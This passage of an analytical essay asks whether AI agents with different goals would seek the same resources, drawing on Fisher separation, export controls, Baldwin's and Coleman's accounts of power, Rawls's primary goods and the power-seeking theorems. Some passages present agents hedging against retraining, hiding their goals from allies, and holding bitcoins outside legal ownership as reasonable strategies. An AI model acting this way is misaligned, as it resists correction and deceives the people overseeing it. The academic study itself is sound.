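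The miners' sites are a reason to doubt that the limit is fixed. Power that ran mining machines in 2024 runs AI computers in 2026 because the new customers were willing to pay more for it. Other heavy users of electricity could also sell their connections if the price rose far enough. These sales would take power from other industries without adding any to the total, so they could relieve a shortage for AI companies but not for the economy as a whole.

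On this evidence, a present-day agent that wants to run its own servers has good reason to secure electric power early, whatever it intends to compute. An agent that rents its computing can leave that problem to its supplier. The telescope builder might do better to look for a site near its glassmakers.

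## Money and influence, which depend on other people

Core Scientific could turn its bitcoins into transformers because other people wanted bitcoins and had transformers to sell. Unlike a generator, a bank balance would be useless on a desert island. Influence depends on other people even more, since it consists of what they are willing to do. The growth models include neither money nor influence, but an AI agent that operates in today's economy will need both.

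### Why owners with different tastes choose the same investment

Irving Fisher, an American economist of the early twentieth century, found conditions under which owners with different tastes would choose the same investments. Economists call this result the Fisher separation theorem because it separates the decision about what to invest in from the one about when to spend.

Suppose an owner can carry out only one of two projects. The quick project pays 130 now, and the slow project pays 150 in a year. Anyone can borrow or lend at 10% interest.

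| What the owner wants | With the quick project | With the slow project |
|---|---|---|
| Everything now | 130 now | 136 now |
| Everything in a year | 143 in a year | 150 in a year |
| 50 now and the rest in a year | 50 now and 88 in a year | 50 now and 95 in a year |

All three owners do better with the slow project, even the one who wants everything now. That owner borrows 136, spends it today, and repays the loan with the 150 that arrives next year. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* describes how the firm first chooses whatever has the highest present value, and its owner then borrows or lends to get the money when they want it.

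Investors can therefore leave the choice of projects to a manager who knows nothing about their preferences, as *Fisher Separation Theorem* (2022) points out. The theorem prover and the telescope builder could own equal shares of the same company, and the stranger could not learn from its accounts what either of them wanted.

Without credit, an owner who needs money today takes the quick project, and one who can wait takes the slow project. Owners can also disagree when credit is available but costly, because separation fails when borrowing and lending rates differ (Puu and Ruiz 2008). If owners can lend at 5% but must pay 20% to borrow, those who want to spend less than 90 today choose the slow project, and those who want to spend more choose the quick one. The gap between the rates matters only because the gain from waiting, about 15.4%, falls inside it. If borrowing cost 12%, all the owners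 would choose the slow project.

An AI agent that can't borrow and has a month to finish its task is in the same position as the owner who needs money today. The stranger could infer from the agent's choice of project how soon it needs money, but not what it needs the money for.

Owners can also disagree about projects because of risk. Suppose glass may be scarce next year, and one project pays 200 in a shortage and 100 otherwise, while another pays 140 either way. If people also trade promises to pay 1 in a shortage and promises to pay 1 if there is none, at the same price, even a cautious owner does better with the uneven project. The owner can sell 50 of the shortage promises, buy 50 of the others, and have 150 either way. *Fisher Separation Theorem* gives the general condition for owners to agree, which is that they can hedge every risk of a project perfectly by trading securities that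 already exist.

AI agents face some risks that nobody insures. If developers retrain an agent to want something else, a payout won't help its original goal unless the agent has arranged for someone else to pursue that goal. An agent that expects to be retrained might reasonably prefer the quick project even at 10% interest.

### Wealth for a small agent, production for a large one

Where Fisher's conditions hold, a small agent doesn't need to own resources in the same proportions as the economy, as the equal returns in Binder's model suggested. It can own whatever earns the best return and buy compute or glass when it needs them. The common bundle is then just wealth, so there are no proportions to disagree about. The philosopher John Rawls also counted income and wealth among the things people want whatever else they want.

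This doesn't mean that an agent should hold cash, because keeping its options open that way costs more the faster the economy grows. In Binder's automated economy, which grows at 0.79 a year, an agent that held interest-free cash for six months would end up about a third poorer than if it had invested. At 5% a year, the loss would be about 2.5%.

The theorem also assumes that owners are too small to affect prices. Suppose the choice is between the slow project, worth 136 today, and a glassworks that is worth 130 but would cut the price of glass by a tenth. A telescope builder that spends 20 on glass would save 2, so it still prefers the slow project. A builder that spends 100 would save 10, so it prefers the glassworks, which is worth 140 to it. The theorem prover buys no glass and chooses the slow project whatever its size. So two agents that agree on every investment while they are small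 can come to disagree because one of them has grown.

An agent that owned the whole economy would have nobody to buy from. However much money it printed, it would have only the compute and energy that its own plants produced, and it would have to decide how much of each to make. This is the planning problem of 1958, so the turnpike result would apply. Most agents fall between this case and that of a buyer with a negligible market share. The larger an agent's share of the markets it buys in, the more its physical mix of resources matters.

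### Where money stops converting

Governments restrict what some sellers can sell. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later the department extended the rules to those too. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for it as well, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments. The H20 was a general processor, but Nvidia had built it for the Chinese market, so much of the investment lost its value when that market closed.

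That August the US government agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chips. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for these sales case by case.

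Two companies with the same bank balance, one in Texas and one in Shanghai, could therefore buy different amounts of compute, and the difference could change within a few months. The Shanghai company would have been equally short of chips whether it wanted to prove theorems or build telescopes, because the obstacle was its location. Either goal would also have given it a reason to stock up before the rules changed again. A company that can't import a chip may be able to rent time on one abroad, but its access then depends on the owner and on another country's rules.

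Other rules do depend on what the buyer wants. American export law also restricts ordinary goods when the seller knows that the buyer intends to use them for certain weapons. Such a buyer can buy less with the same money because of its goal. An agent with an alarming goal can expect the same difficulty with sellers who dislike that goal, even where no law applies.

An AI system also faces limits that a company doesn't. In the United States and almost everywhere else, it isn't a legal person, so it can't own property or be a party to a contract. Two programs can still form a contract under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, even if no person was aware of what they did. But the contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. If an AI agent earns a million dollars in its employer's account, the employer owns the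 money and can spend it on something else.

Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because whoever knows the secret key to a bitcoin address can spend the bitcoins there. An AI agent could control bitcoins without legally owning them, and could use them to pay sellers who accept bitcoin and don't ask who is paying. It would have more trouble buying something like the land and substation in Muskogee, because somebody has to hold the title and sign the agreement with the utility.

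An agent could ask a person to hold property on its behalf, but the person could keep it. If the chance of that is 5% a year and the property grows at 5%, its expected value to the agent falls slightly each year (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975). In Binder's fast-growing economy, the property would more than double each year, so the arrangement would still be very profitable. An agent that seeks money, as some have in tests, is therefore often relying on somebody's continued cooperation without having secured it.

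Money remains the strongest of the four candidates for an agent that owns it securely, because the agent can decide later what to buy. For an AI agent without property rights, money is useful only to the extent that the agent can influence the money's legal owner.

### The dispute over whether power is like money

International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether power works in politics the way money works in markets. They usually use the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

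David Baldwin, another American political scientist, has been the most persistent critic of the comparison with money. He criticised it in *Money and Power* (1971) and developed the case in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), which argued that the owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory, but a country with the means to deter a nuclear attack can't easily convert them into leadership of the Third World. He had the Vietnam War in mind. Some observers said the United States lost because it had the power but lacked the skill or will to use it. Baldwin compared the loser to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", and thought it more useful to ask whether the power was of the right kind.

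Baldwin also argued that a resource that helps in one situation can do harm in another. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose, and a country's nuclear weapons make it harder for one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank high in fungibility, and two-headed goats and hula hoops to rank low. But he held that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money.

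Baldwin recounts how Ray Cline, a former senior CIA official, scored the power of forty countries by adding up population, territory, economic capability and military capability, then multiplying the total by a score for strategy and will. The Soviet Union got 67.5 units and the United States 35. Cline gave high marks for strategy to countries with clear plans for international aggrandisement, so the Soviet Union scored 0.8 and the United States 0.3. The index was meant to measure power in general, but it favoured a particular goal, and a country that wanted only to be left alone would have scored badly even if it succeeded.

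Saving money is prudent for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need, because the same savings will pay a druggist, a farmer or a bank. Baldwin pointed out that saving up power works differently, because preparing for one emergency can make another worse. A country that stores seven years' worth of food against a famine will find it harder to refuse poor countries that ask for food aid. A telescope builder that befriended every airline in case it needed to ship mirrors might lose the support of campaigners against airport noise near its observatory.

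The political scientist Robert Art took the other side in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996). Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered him in the same issue of the journal with *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999). Among other things, they debated the claim, which Baldwin attributes to Art and Kenneth Waltz, that power becomes more fungible as a state gets more of it.

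In *Power and International Relations*, Baldwin replies that a rich person can buy more things than a poor person, but a rich person's dollar is no more fungible than anyone else's, because fungibility concerns the uses of a given amount. This seems right, but a state with many kinds of resources is more likely to have the one a new situation requires, and it would lose less than a small state if its goals changed. That advantage comes from the variety of its resources, so it doesn't help a small agent decide which kind of influence to acquire first.

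Art also argued that national leaders can sometimes roughly judge one another's capabilities, even without a precise measure. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, replies that such estimates are conventions, which help leaders to bargain only if the leaders agree on them. One could say the same of money, since a banknote is worth something only because people accept it. But nearly everybody in a country accepts the same banknotes, at a value that anyone can look up. Estimates of power are less precise, and a government may accept its neighbour's estimate in talks about a border but reject it in talks about fishing rights.

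Baldwin advised starting from the assumption that a power resource works only in particular situations, and relaxing that assumption as evidence of wider use appears. This is sensible for predictions about AI agents too. Anyone who claims that agents with different goals will all seek influence should be able to say whom they will seek to influence, and to do what. The theorem prover may need influence over the people who approve power lines in North Dakota, and the telescope builder over a village that owns a mountaintop.

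### Why allies respond to the goal itself

The sociologist James Coleman found a similar limit in ordinary social life. In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988), he used the term social capital for resources that people have because of their relations with others, and examined three forms: obligations and expectations, channels of information, and social norms. For example, merchants in New York's wholesale diamond market gave each other bags of stones to inspect in private, without insurance. Close ties of family, neighbourhood and religion made this safe, and merchants without them would have needed expensive contracts and guarantees.

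Coleman wrote that social capital is not completely fungible, and that a form that helps with some actions can be useless or harmful for others. A diamond merchant's good reputation would be little help in getting a building permit. If he wanted to expose fraud in the trade, the ties that protected his stones would make that harder.

Coleman also compared obligations to credit slips. If I help you move house, I hold a slip that only you will redeem, and only with things you can do. Suppose the theorem prover does a favour for an engineer at the electricity company. The engineer may be able to explain how to apply for a connection, but can't prove a lemma in return. The telescope builder might value the same slip more or less, depending on where it plans to put its furnaces. Money avoids this problem because a seller can spend it with somebody else.

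Influence, like specialised equipment, suits some jobs better than others. Unlike equipment, it depends on people who care what their help is for. If a thousand people ally with an agent because they love the night sky, the agent can't move them to a campaign for brightly lit data centres as it could move a thousand processors to a new program. Some would leave, and some would join the other side.

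Guzzini makes a related point with an example from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. A sentry aims his gun at an intruder and orders him to stop. If the intruder is a soldier who obeys sentries out of duty, the gun makes no difference. If he wants to die, the gun gives the sentry no power over him, and he may even be using the sentry. What the gun achieves therefore depends on what the intruder values. Guzzini adds that a resource's worth also depends on whether the parties are friends or enemies, since military force that is useful against enemies is hardly usable against allies.

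Astronomers may support the telescope builder's goal, while people who regard the telescope's mountain as sacred may oppose it. Probably nobody cares about the goal of the agent that wants 32 paperclips. The same effort yields these agents different amounts of influence, because an agent's goal affects how much people help it. In the growth models, an agent's goal affected which goods it wanted but never changed a recipe. A recipe for influence would need the agent's goal, or what people believe the goal to be, as an ingredient.

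### Office, trust and an audience

Defenders of influence as an all-purpose resource can reply that some kinds of influence serve many ends. A minister can act on schools one week and railways the next, people who trust a doctor about medicine often listen to her about politics, and a broadcaster with a million listeners can talk to them about a different subject.

Suppose an agent publishes an astronomy newsletter with 100,000 readers and makes ten appeals for help. The share of readers who help and the share who cancel their subscriptions depend on the cause.

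| Cause | Readers who help each time | Readers who cancel each time | Total acts of help from ten appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new telescope | 5% | 1% | about 47,800 |
| Cheaper electricity for a theorem prover | 1% | 3% | about 8,800 |
| Bright lighting near an observatory | 0.1% | 20% | about 450 |

The audience is somewhat useful for all three causes, as the reply predicts. But the theorem prover gets only 18% of what the telescope builder gets, and the agent that wants bright lights gets about 1%. The 18% is close to what aerospace profilers fetched at resale. An agent that already had this newsletter could use it for most purposes. An agent choosing what to build would do better to start a newsletter for readers who might favour its own goal, and the stranger could learn a good deal from its choice of readers.

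The theorem prover could also sell the newsletter to the telescope builder and spend the money on electricity. The sale would work only if the readers stayed, and they might leave when they learned why the newsletter was sold. Selling advertising would be a less risky way to make money from the readers, but many of the ads would presumably be for telescopes.

An agent might avoid these losses by hiding its goal, because allies can only respond to the goal they know about. It would have to keep the goal hidden for as long as it needed its allies. If they have a 10% chance of finding out each year, the chance that they still don't know is about 59% after five years and 12% after twenty. Longer plans made the goal matter less in the growth models, but when the goal is hidden, longer plans make the agent more likely to be found out and lose the influence it built up.

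Public office is more general than an audience in some ways, since it carries powers that don't depend on what anyone thinks of a particular decision. An AI system can't sit on a state's utility commission, but a commissioner who took its advice could help the theorem prover get a power line for a data centre, or the telescope builder get one for a glass furnace. But she has to give reasons for her decisions, courts can overturn them, and she may lose the job if she always favours the same applicant. The office is useful for many goals as long as she doesn't openly serve any one of them very much. It would also do little for an agent whose site was in another state.

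Whether an agent keeps people's trust when its goal changes depends on what they trust it to do. People who trust it to protect the night sky will withdraw their trust when it changes its goal, but people who trust it to pay its bills and deliver on time have less reason to care. An electricity company, a landlord and a lawyer would all prefer a customer who pays, whatever the customer's goal. This kind of reputation comes closest to an all-purpose form of influence, and Baldwin's high ranking for credible promises supports this. It also costs little extra, because an agent earns it by paying for things it was going to buy anyway. But it is narrower than what people usually mean by influence, since a supplier who trusts an agent to pay will sell it steel but won't vote the way it wants.

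Influence also can't keep growing in fixed proportion to the agent's other resources, as the von Neumann ray would require. An agent that began with a thousand human allies and doubled all its stocks together would need more than eight billion allies after 23 doublings, which is more than the world's population. Long before that, its influence would have to shrink relative to its compute and energy. Allies that were AI agents could multiply as fast as the chips they ran on, but their help would survive a change in the agent's goal only if they cared about something other than that goal.

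## Rawls's primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defined primary goods as the things a rational person wants whatever else that person wants. They are rights, liberties, opportunities, powers, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of a society's institutions that help people feel that they and their plans matter. Rawls's account is probably the best-known claim in philosophy that one bundle serves every goal.

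### What the list is for

Rawls was looking for fair rules for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. He imagined people choosing the rules in what he called the original position, where nobody knows their own class, talents, religion or plans, so nobody can design the rules to favour themselves. But people who don't know what they want seem to have no basis for choosing anything.

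A guardian managing a baby's inheritance can't know whether the child will become a monk, a pilot or a violinist, but she may still be confident that some money, a choice of careers and the freedom to follow any religion or none would help. People in the original position don't know their own goals either, but they can compare two sets of rules by asking which would give them more primary goods.

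The list also helps Rawls identify who is worst off. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. If an unskilled worker and an entrepreneur could earn $20,000 each under one economic system, $24,000 and $60,000 under a second, or $22,000 and $100,000 under a third, the principle selects the second, although total income is highest under the third. Without primary goods, Rawls would have to compare how satisfied people are or how good their lives are, and citizens disagree about what makes a life good.

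The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2013) says in *The Indexing Problem Part One* that Rawls's whole philosophy rests on the claim that his theory can replace moral judgements with judgements of rational prudence. It can do so only if the list of primary goods contains no moral judgement about how to live. Most objections to primary goods are reasons to think that the list contains such a judgement or can't serve its purpose without one.

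### Ways of life that the list serves badly

Rawls argued in 1971 that people who don't yet know their plans lose nothing by asking for a larger share of primary goods, because nobody has to accept it. This holds even if they turn out to be monks who have taken a vow of poverty and don't want more income.

Two objections published in 1973 are harder to answer. Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in a review of Rawls's book, both argued that the list favours some ways of life over others. Nagel argued that the goods help people to pursue separate plans, but do less for those who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society.

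Suppose Leo wants to sail and Ruth wants to live in a village where everyone farms the same land and rests on the same day. Leo needs a boat, free weekends and permission to leave the harbour, and primary goods will get him all three. Ruth needs her neighbours to stay. If the village needs 80 of its 100 families to keep its irrigation channels open, and 30 of them use their freedom and savings to move to the city, the village can't survive. Refusing her own share of primary goods, as the monk does, wouldn't help Ruth, because her neighbours would still have theirs.

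Ruth could look for people who agree with her, since freedom of association is on the list. This often works for people who want to live in a monastery or a commune, but not for someone whose good life requires a whole country to live in a certain way. Rawls held that anyone who enjoys seeing others with less liberty has no claim to that enjoyment, but Ruth doesn't want to oppress anybody. Although she still has uses for income and freedom of worship, equal shares help her much less than they help Leo.

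### The same goods in different hands

People with the same plans can also need different amounts of primary goods. In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) gave the example of a disabled person who has the same income as everyone else. Under the difference principle, the disability does not affect this person's share, which depends only on the goods people have.

Suppose two neighbours sing in the same choir, which meets fifty times a year. One takes the bus, which costs $4 return, and the other uses a wheelchair and needs an adapted taxi, which costs $70 return. Getting to choir costs the first neighbour $200 a year and the second $3,500. If the hall has steps and no ramp, the second neighbour can't get in, however much they spend on travel.

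Sen thought that Rawls's framework contained an element of "fetishism", because it treats goods as the advantage itself when the advantage lies in what goods do for people. He did not regard disability as a rare exception, since people's needs also vary with their health, climate, location, working conditions and body size, which affects how much food and clothing they require. Needs also vary between societies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith on how a country's wealth and customs affect which goods people regard as necessities.

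Comparing people's satisfaction wouldn't solve the problem either. Sen imagined a disabled person who can't get about but is cheerful by temperament and as happy as anyone else, and so has no claim to help on the grounds of unhappiness. Sen proposed comparing what he called basic capabilities, such as being able to move around, feed oneself and take part in community life.

Rawls replied in *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). He set special medical needs aside and assumed that every citizen's capacities fall within a normal range, hoping to extend the theory to harder cases later. In a footnote, he accepted that those cases would require a different or broader notion than primary goods, and that Sen's notion might be an essential complement. Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, argues that a theory must be able to represent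 an inequality before it can help us decide whether the inequality is unfair. A list of goods doesn't meet that requirement because it doesn't capture the difference between the two singers.

Rawls was less accommodating about expensive tastes. He compared a person content with milk, bread and beans with one distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He thought the second had no claim to a larger income, because citizens have some part in forming their own preferences. Sen also saw it as an advantage of primary goods that people don't get a larger share for being hard to please.

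### Weighing one good against another

Even if everybody wanted every good on the list and could use it equally well, Rawls would need to compare bundles that contain different amounts of each. Everyone can agree that a bundle with more of one good and no less of the others is better. But in *The Indexing Problem*, Wolff (2022) asks how a rational person should choose between two principles if one would lead to more income but less power. Rawls's answer was an index, a single number that combines all the goods.

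Suppose a country could organise its economy around conventional firms or worker-run firms. The worst-off workers would earn more in the first economy and have more say in their work in the second. Leo, who is saving for his boat, gives income a weight of 80% and having a say 20%. Ruth, who wants to share her work with others, gives them 30% and 70%.

| | Conventional firms | Worker-run firms |
|---|---|---|
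| Income, in thousands of dollars | 50 | 40 |
| Say at work, scored out of 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Worth to Leo | 44 | 38 |
| Worth to Ruth | 29 | 33 |

No index can match both of their rankings. If it gives income more than half of the weight, it ranks conventional firms higher, which contradicts Ruth's ranking. If it gives income less than half, it ranks them lower, which contradicts Leo's. At exactly half, both systems score 35, but neither Ruth nor Leo ranks them as equal.

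The scores for say at work cause a further difficulty because say at work has no natural unit. An assessor who scored the two systems 25 and 28, instead of 20 and 30, would still report that workers have more say in the second. With equal weights, conventional firms would then win by 37.5 to 34. With scores of 10 and 40, worker-run firms would win by 40 to 30.

One kind of index avoids this difficulty. If we know only who has more of each good, and not how much more, then every conflict between two goods has the same form, in which one bundle has more of the first good and the other has more of the second. An index that favours the first good in one such conflict must therefore favour it in all of them, however small the gain in that good and however large the loss in the other. Rawls gives liberty this absolute priority over the other goods, though Wolff thinks he had very little ground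 for it. Few people would want to rank income and having a say at work in this way.

The priority of liberty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Rawls's just society, all citizens have the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so only income and wealth, the powers attached to offices, and the social bases of self-respect can differ, and he leaves these to the index. In the 1982 essay he mostly considers a simplified difference principle that counts only income and wealth. He remarks that this version presumably can't settle the choice between a property-owning democracy and democratic socialism, which is close to the choice in the table.

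The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that counting only income can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that one arrangement is better than another if everyone prefers it. Suppose the worst-off workers could earn $22,000 for a 45-hour week or $20,000 for a 35-hour week, and everyone in the society prefers the shorter week. A principle that counts only income would still choose the longer one. Rawls did not think this conflict was serious, because the Pareto principle has a subordinate place in his theory.

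Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, complained that Rawls gave no adequate directions for constructing the index, and proposed a version of the principle that does without one. It uses a partial ordering of people's prospects, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked, as can also happen when situations are ranked by how much power they offer. A partial ordering can respect both Leo's view and Ruth's by leaving the two systems unranked. But if one group of workers has more income and another has more say, it may also fail to identify which group is worse off, as the difference principle requires.

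Sen's capabilities have the same problem. He acknowledged that weighing the ability to move about against the ability to take part in community life would require conventions about their relative importance, and that those conventions would depend on the society.

### What Rawls changed in 1982

Rawls admitted in his essay that the 1971 book had been ambiguous about whether the list of primary goods followed from facts about people's wants or depended on a particular idea of what a person is. He settled on the second, starting from citizens as free and equal people who cooperate on fair terms over a complete life. Their two most important capacities are a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth doing. The primary goods are what citizens need to develop and use these capacities and to pursue their aims.

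| Primary good | Why citizens need it |
|---|---|
| Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought and conscience | To develop both capacities |
| Free movement and choice of occupation | To pursue their aims and to change them |
| Powers of offices and positions of responsibility | To exercise their abilities to govern themselves and work with others |
| Income and wealth | To achieve a wide range of ends by exchange |
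| Social bases of self-respect | To have a sense of their own worth and act with confidence |

This changes what counts as evidence against the list. Under the 1971 account, a rational person who didn't want one of the goods would have been a counterexample. In the revised account, Rawls says we shouldn't find primary goods by surveying people's final ends and looking for the means they have in common. He thought there might be few ends, if any, that people usually share.

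Suppose Ruth believes that God has settled how she should live, and she has no wish to be able to change her mind. Rawls's revised list still protects her ability to do so, but he can no longer tell her that she would want this protection whatever else she wanted. He can say only that citizens who live together on fair terms need it, and she may reject that idea of a citizen. The list therefore rests on a moral ideal, so rational prudence alone can't support it. Rawls also didn't promise that every way of life would do equally well. He thought it neither possible nor desirable to enable everyone to advance their final ends, whatever these are, since some people want to oppress others.

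Rawls kept neutrality between the ways of life that are compatible with justice. Public institutions don't rank them, and what a citizen gets doesn't depend on whether officials like the citizen's goals. He also kept the claim that citizens need roughly the same primary goods, however different their plans are.

But primary goods fit most citizens' plans partly because of what Rawls asks of the citizens. He expects them to adapt their aims to the share of primary goods they can foresee, and those who develop expensive tastes must manage as best they can. If people shape their plans to suit a bundle, the fact that it suits most of those plans is weaker evidence that it was neutral to begin with.

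In the same essay he discusses another way to find a common standard, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's. If two people's preferences differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their upbringing, and Kolm makes that cause part of the options they compare. Leo and Ruth might then agree that sailing is better for someone with Leo's upbringing and village life is better for someone with Ruth's. This can make any two people agree, but it doesn't tell a government how much income or liberty to provide.

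### The three questions

Most of the goods on the list help citizens carry out a wide range of plans. They aren't equally useful, as Ruth's village shows, and some people would rather not have more of a particular good. Since 1982 the claim has covered only people who at least implicitly accept Rawls's idea of a citizen, so it was never tested against every possible goal.

People don't want the goods in the same proportions. Rawls requires one index for everybody, but its weights come from the priority of liberty and from decisions he leaves to later stages of lawmaking. He described such an index as close to a construct that people build for moral argument, valuable because they can accept it. A society can fix the proportions in this way even when its members' goals don't determine them.

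People in the original position hardly need to ask whether primary goods are worth what one gives up to get them, because they are choosing rules and give up nothing by asking for a larger share. In an actual society, Leo has to work to pay for his boat, which leaves him less time to sail.

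## Choices by agents whose goals are unknown

Unlike people in Rawls's original position, who don't know their own goals, the theorem prover and the telescope builder know what they want, and only the stranger watching them doesn't. Several writers have tried to prove what such an observer could predict. Tarsney and Gallow both assume the agent's goal is drawn at random, then work out which options the agent would probably choose.

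### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked the simpler question of when an agent would take resources from a place it had no interest in. Their model divides the universe into regions, each in some state, and at every step the agent chooses an action for each region. Some actions need resources, which they may use up, return or increase. The agent scores each region's final state and wants the highest total.

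"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" defines a cheap lunch as a series of actions in one region that returns whatever the agent puts in and at some point yields more. An agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there, as long as it uses only resources that would otherwise sit idle. If the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere, all its best plans take something from the region. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, if its gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

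They illustrate the results with a universe of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X (disordered), and the agent wants 1s. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy, which is enough to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose the agent cares about one region, which contains four 0s, and is indifferent to a neighbouring region, which also has four bits. Using only its own region, it can burn two of the 0s to convert the other two, and it finishes with two 1s. If it burns all four bits next door instead, it finishes with four 1s.

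The agent keeps all its resources in a single pool and can send any of them to any region. By assumption, a unit of energy in the bit universe works equally well everywhere. In the general model, a region may have no use for a given resource, so the conclusion depends on whether the resources gained make something better possible. For example, a telescope builder that needs old mirrors to make new ones, and has none, would gain nothing from burning its neighbour's bits.

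The model also leaves out most of what an agent gives up to acquire things. The agent acts in every region at every step, so gathering resources in one region never takes time away from another. A nurse who tried to make a billion dollars would have to give up time for other things. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that a superintelligent system would find Earth's resources not worth taking, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. But that is under three kilowatt-hours, and an agent that had to buy the land and the solar panels might reasonably decide the energy wasn't worth the price.

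Compute is hard to represent in the model because the agent is outside the universe and uses no resources to plan. The paper suggests treating compute as a resource that lets the agent act more often, say every turn instead of every hundred turns, but acknowledges that this is ad hoc. Because the bit universe has only one resource, it can't show whether different agents would want several resources in the same proportions.

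Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results unsurprising for agents that don't care about people, comparing them to himself grinding coffee beans every morning with little care for the beans' welfare. He thinks an argument about AI risk has to deal with agents that do care about people. For those agents, the model describes a trade-off between regions, and moral philosophers have long discussed such trade-offs and proposed many ways to rule out the worst ones. He adds that the agent's designers would presumably choose how much weight it gives to each region. If they gave the region where humans live a high weight, the agent would move resources into it.

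This is a good objection to the conclusion that such agents would strip the Earth. It matters less to the question of a common bundle, because an agent that cared most about the human region would still want energy and would burn bits somewhere else to get it. The weights determine whose resources the agent takes, and nearly every set of weights in this universe gives it a use for energy. An agent that wanted Xs would be an exception, because it would burn every bit it could reach and have no use for the energy.

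### Resources that help in every direction

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the odds it can bring about, without using regions. For example, a county board might be deciding whether to give a mountaintop to an observatory, a data centre or a nature reserve. An agent with no influence on the board faces fixed odds, say 50%, 30% and 20%. An agent with some influence can choose from a range of odds, and a wider range is more power in Tarsney's sense.

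The agent scores each outcome, and the scores are drawn at random. Tarsney assumes only that the draw doesn't favour any outcome over another, that every pattern of scores is possible, and that the agent practically never likes all the outcomes equally.

Suppose extra money would let the agent shift up to five percentage points of probability from any use of the mountaintop to any other. The money helps the agent whichever use it prefers. Tarsney proves that the same is true of any resource that widens, in every direction, the range of odds the agent can bring about. The wider range includes a slight change to the odds the agent liked best before, with a little probability moved from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. So every agent prefers the wider range, unless it doesn't care what happens.

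Agents can all want the money and still disagree about how much it is worth. Suppose trying to get it risks the agent's worst outcome.

| What the agent wants | Chance of getting it now | Chance with the money | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observatory | 50% | 55% | 9% |
| The reserve | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| Anything but the reserve | 80% | 85% | 6% |

An agent that wants the reserve would accept more than three times the risk that an agent trying to prevent it would. Even in this ideal case, once the risk passes 6%, the same resource is worth pursuing for one goal but not the other.

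Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute could widen an agent's range in this way, but says the idea involves "quite a bit of idealization". Getting a resource usually rules out some other option. For example, an agent that spends June earning money can't work on its proof that month. The condition also fails if the agent can already make even one outcome certain or impossible, because no resource can raise a chance above 100% or lower it below zero. Tarsney thinks real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that meet the condition.

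A weaker result covers resources that add some possibilities without removing any. A randomly chosen agent is more likely to take such a resource than to refuse it, because some agents gain from it and none lose. Free information is the best example, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Compute can produce information, but getting it takes money or time, so the guarantee that no agent loses no longer applies.

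Having more options doesn't help an agent if they all favour an outcome it doesn't want. Tarsney gives an example that we can apply to the mountaintop. The agent can accept fixed odds of 1/2 for the observatory, 1/3 for the data centre and 1/6 for the reserve. Or it can choose between two other sets of odds that both favour the data centre: in the same order, 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The choice gives the agent more power if power is measured by counting options. But an agent that prefers the observatory to the data centre will take the fixed odds, and one with the opposite preference will take the choice. If preferences are assigned at random, both kinds of agent are equally likely.

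### A veto or a backer

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof holds whenever there are more than two outcomes, so it covers the mountaintop case, which has three.

The agent can have either influence or money, but not both. With influence, it can veto one of the three uses, and the board then tosses a coin between the other two. With money, it can back one use, which then has a 3/5 chance of being chosen, while the others have 1/5 each. The table shows the chance that an agent gets a result it likes.

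| | With the veto | With the backing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that dreads one use and is happy with the other two | 1 | 4/5 |
| Agent that wants one use and cares nothing for the other two | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that wants to avoid the data centre vetoes it, because backing the observatory would still leave the data centre a 1/5 chance. The agent that wants only the observatory does better by backing it than by vetoing a rival, which would give the observatory a 1/2 chance.

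If nearly all the agents that chance might produce were the dreading kind, and each use were equally likely to be the one they dread, nearly all would choose the veto. If nearly all were instead the kind that wants one thing, nearly all would choose the backing. Both populations satisfy Tarsney's three assumptions, as long as they include a few agents of every other kind. An observer who knows only that those assumptions are true therefore can't say which option an agent is more likely to choose.

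Most agents would fall in between. Let the agent's favourite use score 1, its least favourite 0, and the remaining one m. The veto is then worth (1 + m)/2 and the backing 3/5 + m/5, so the veto is better if m is above 1/3. If the three original scores were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents would choose the veto, but that figure depends on the assumption about the scores.

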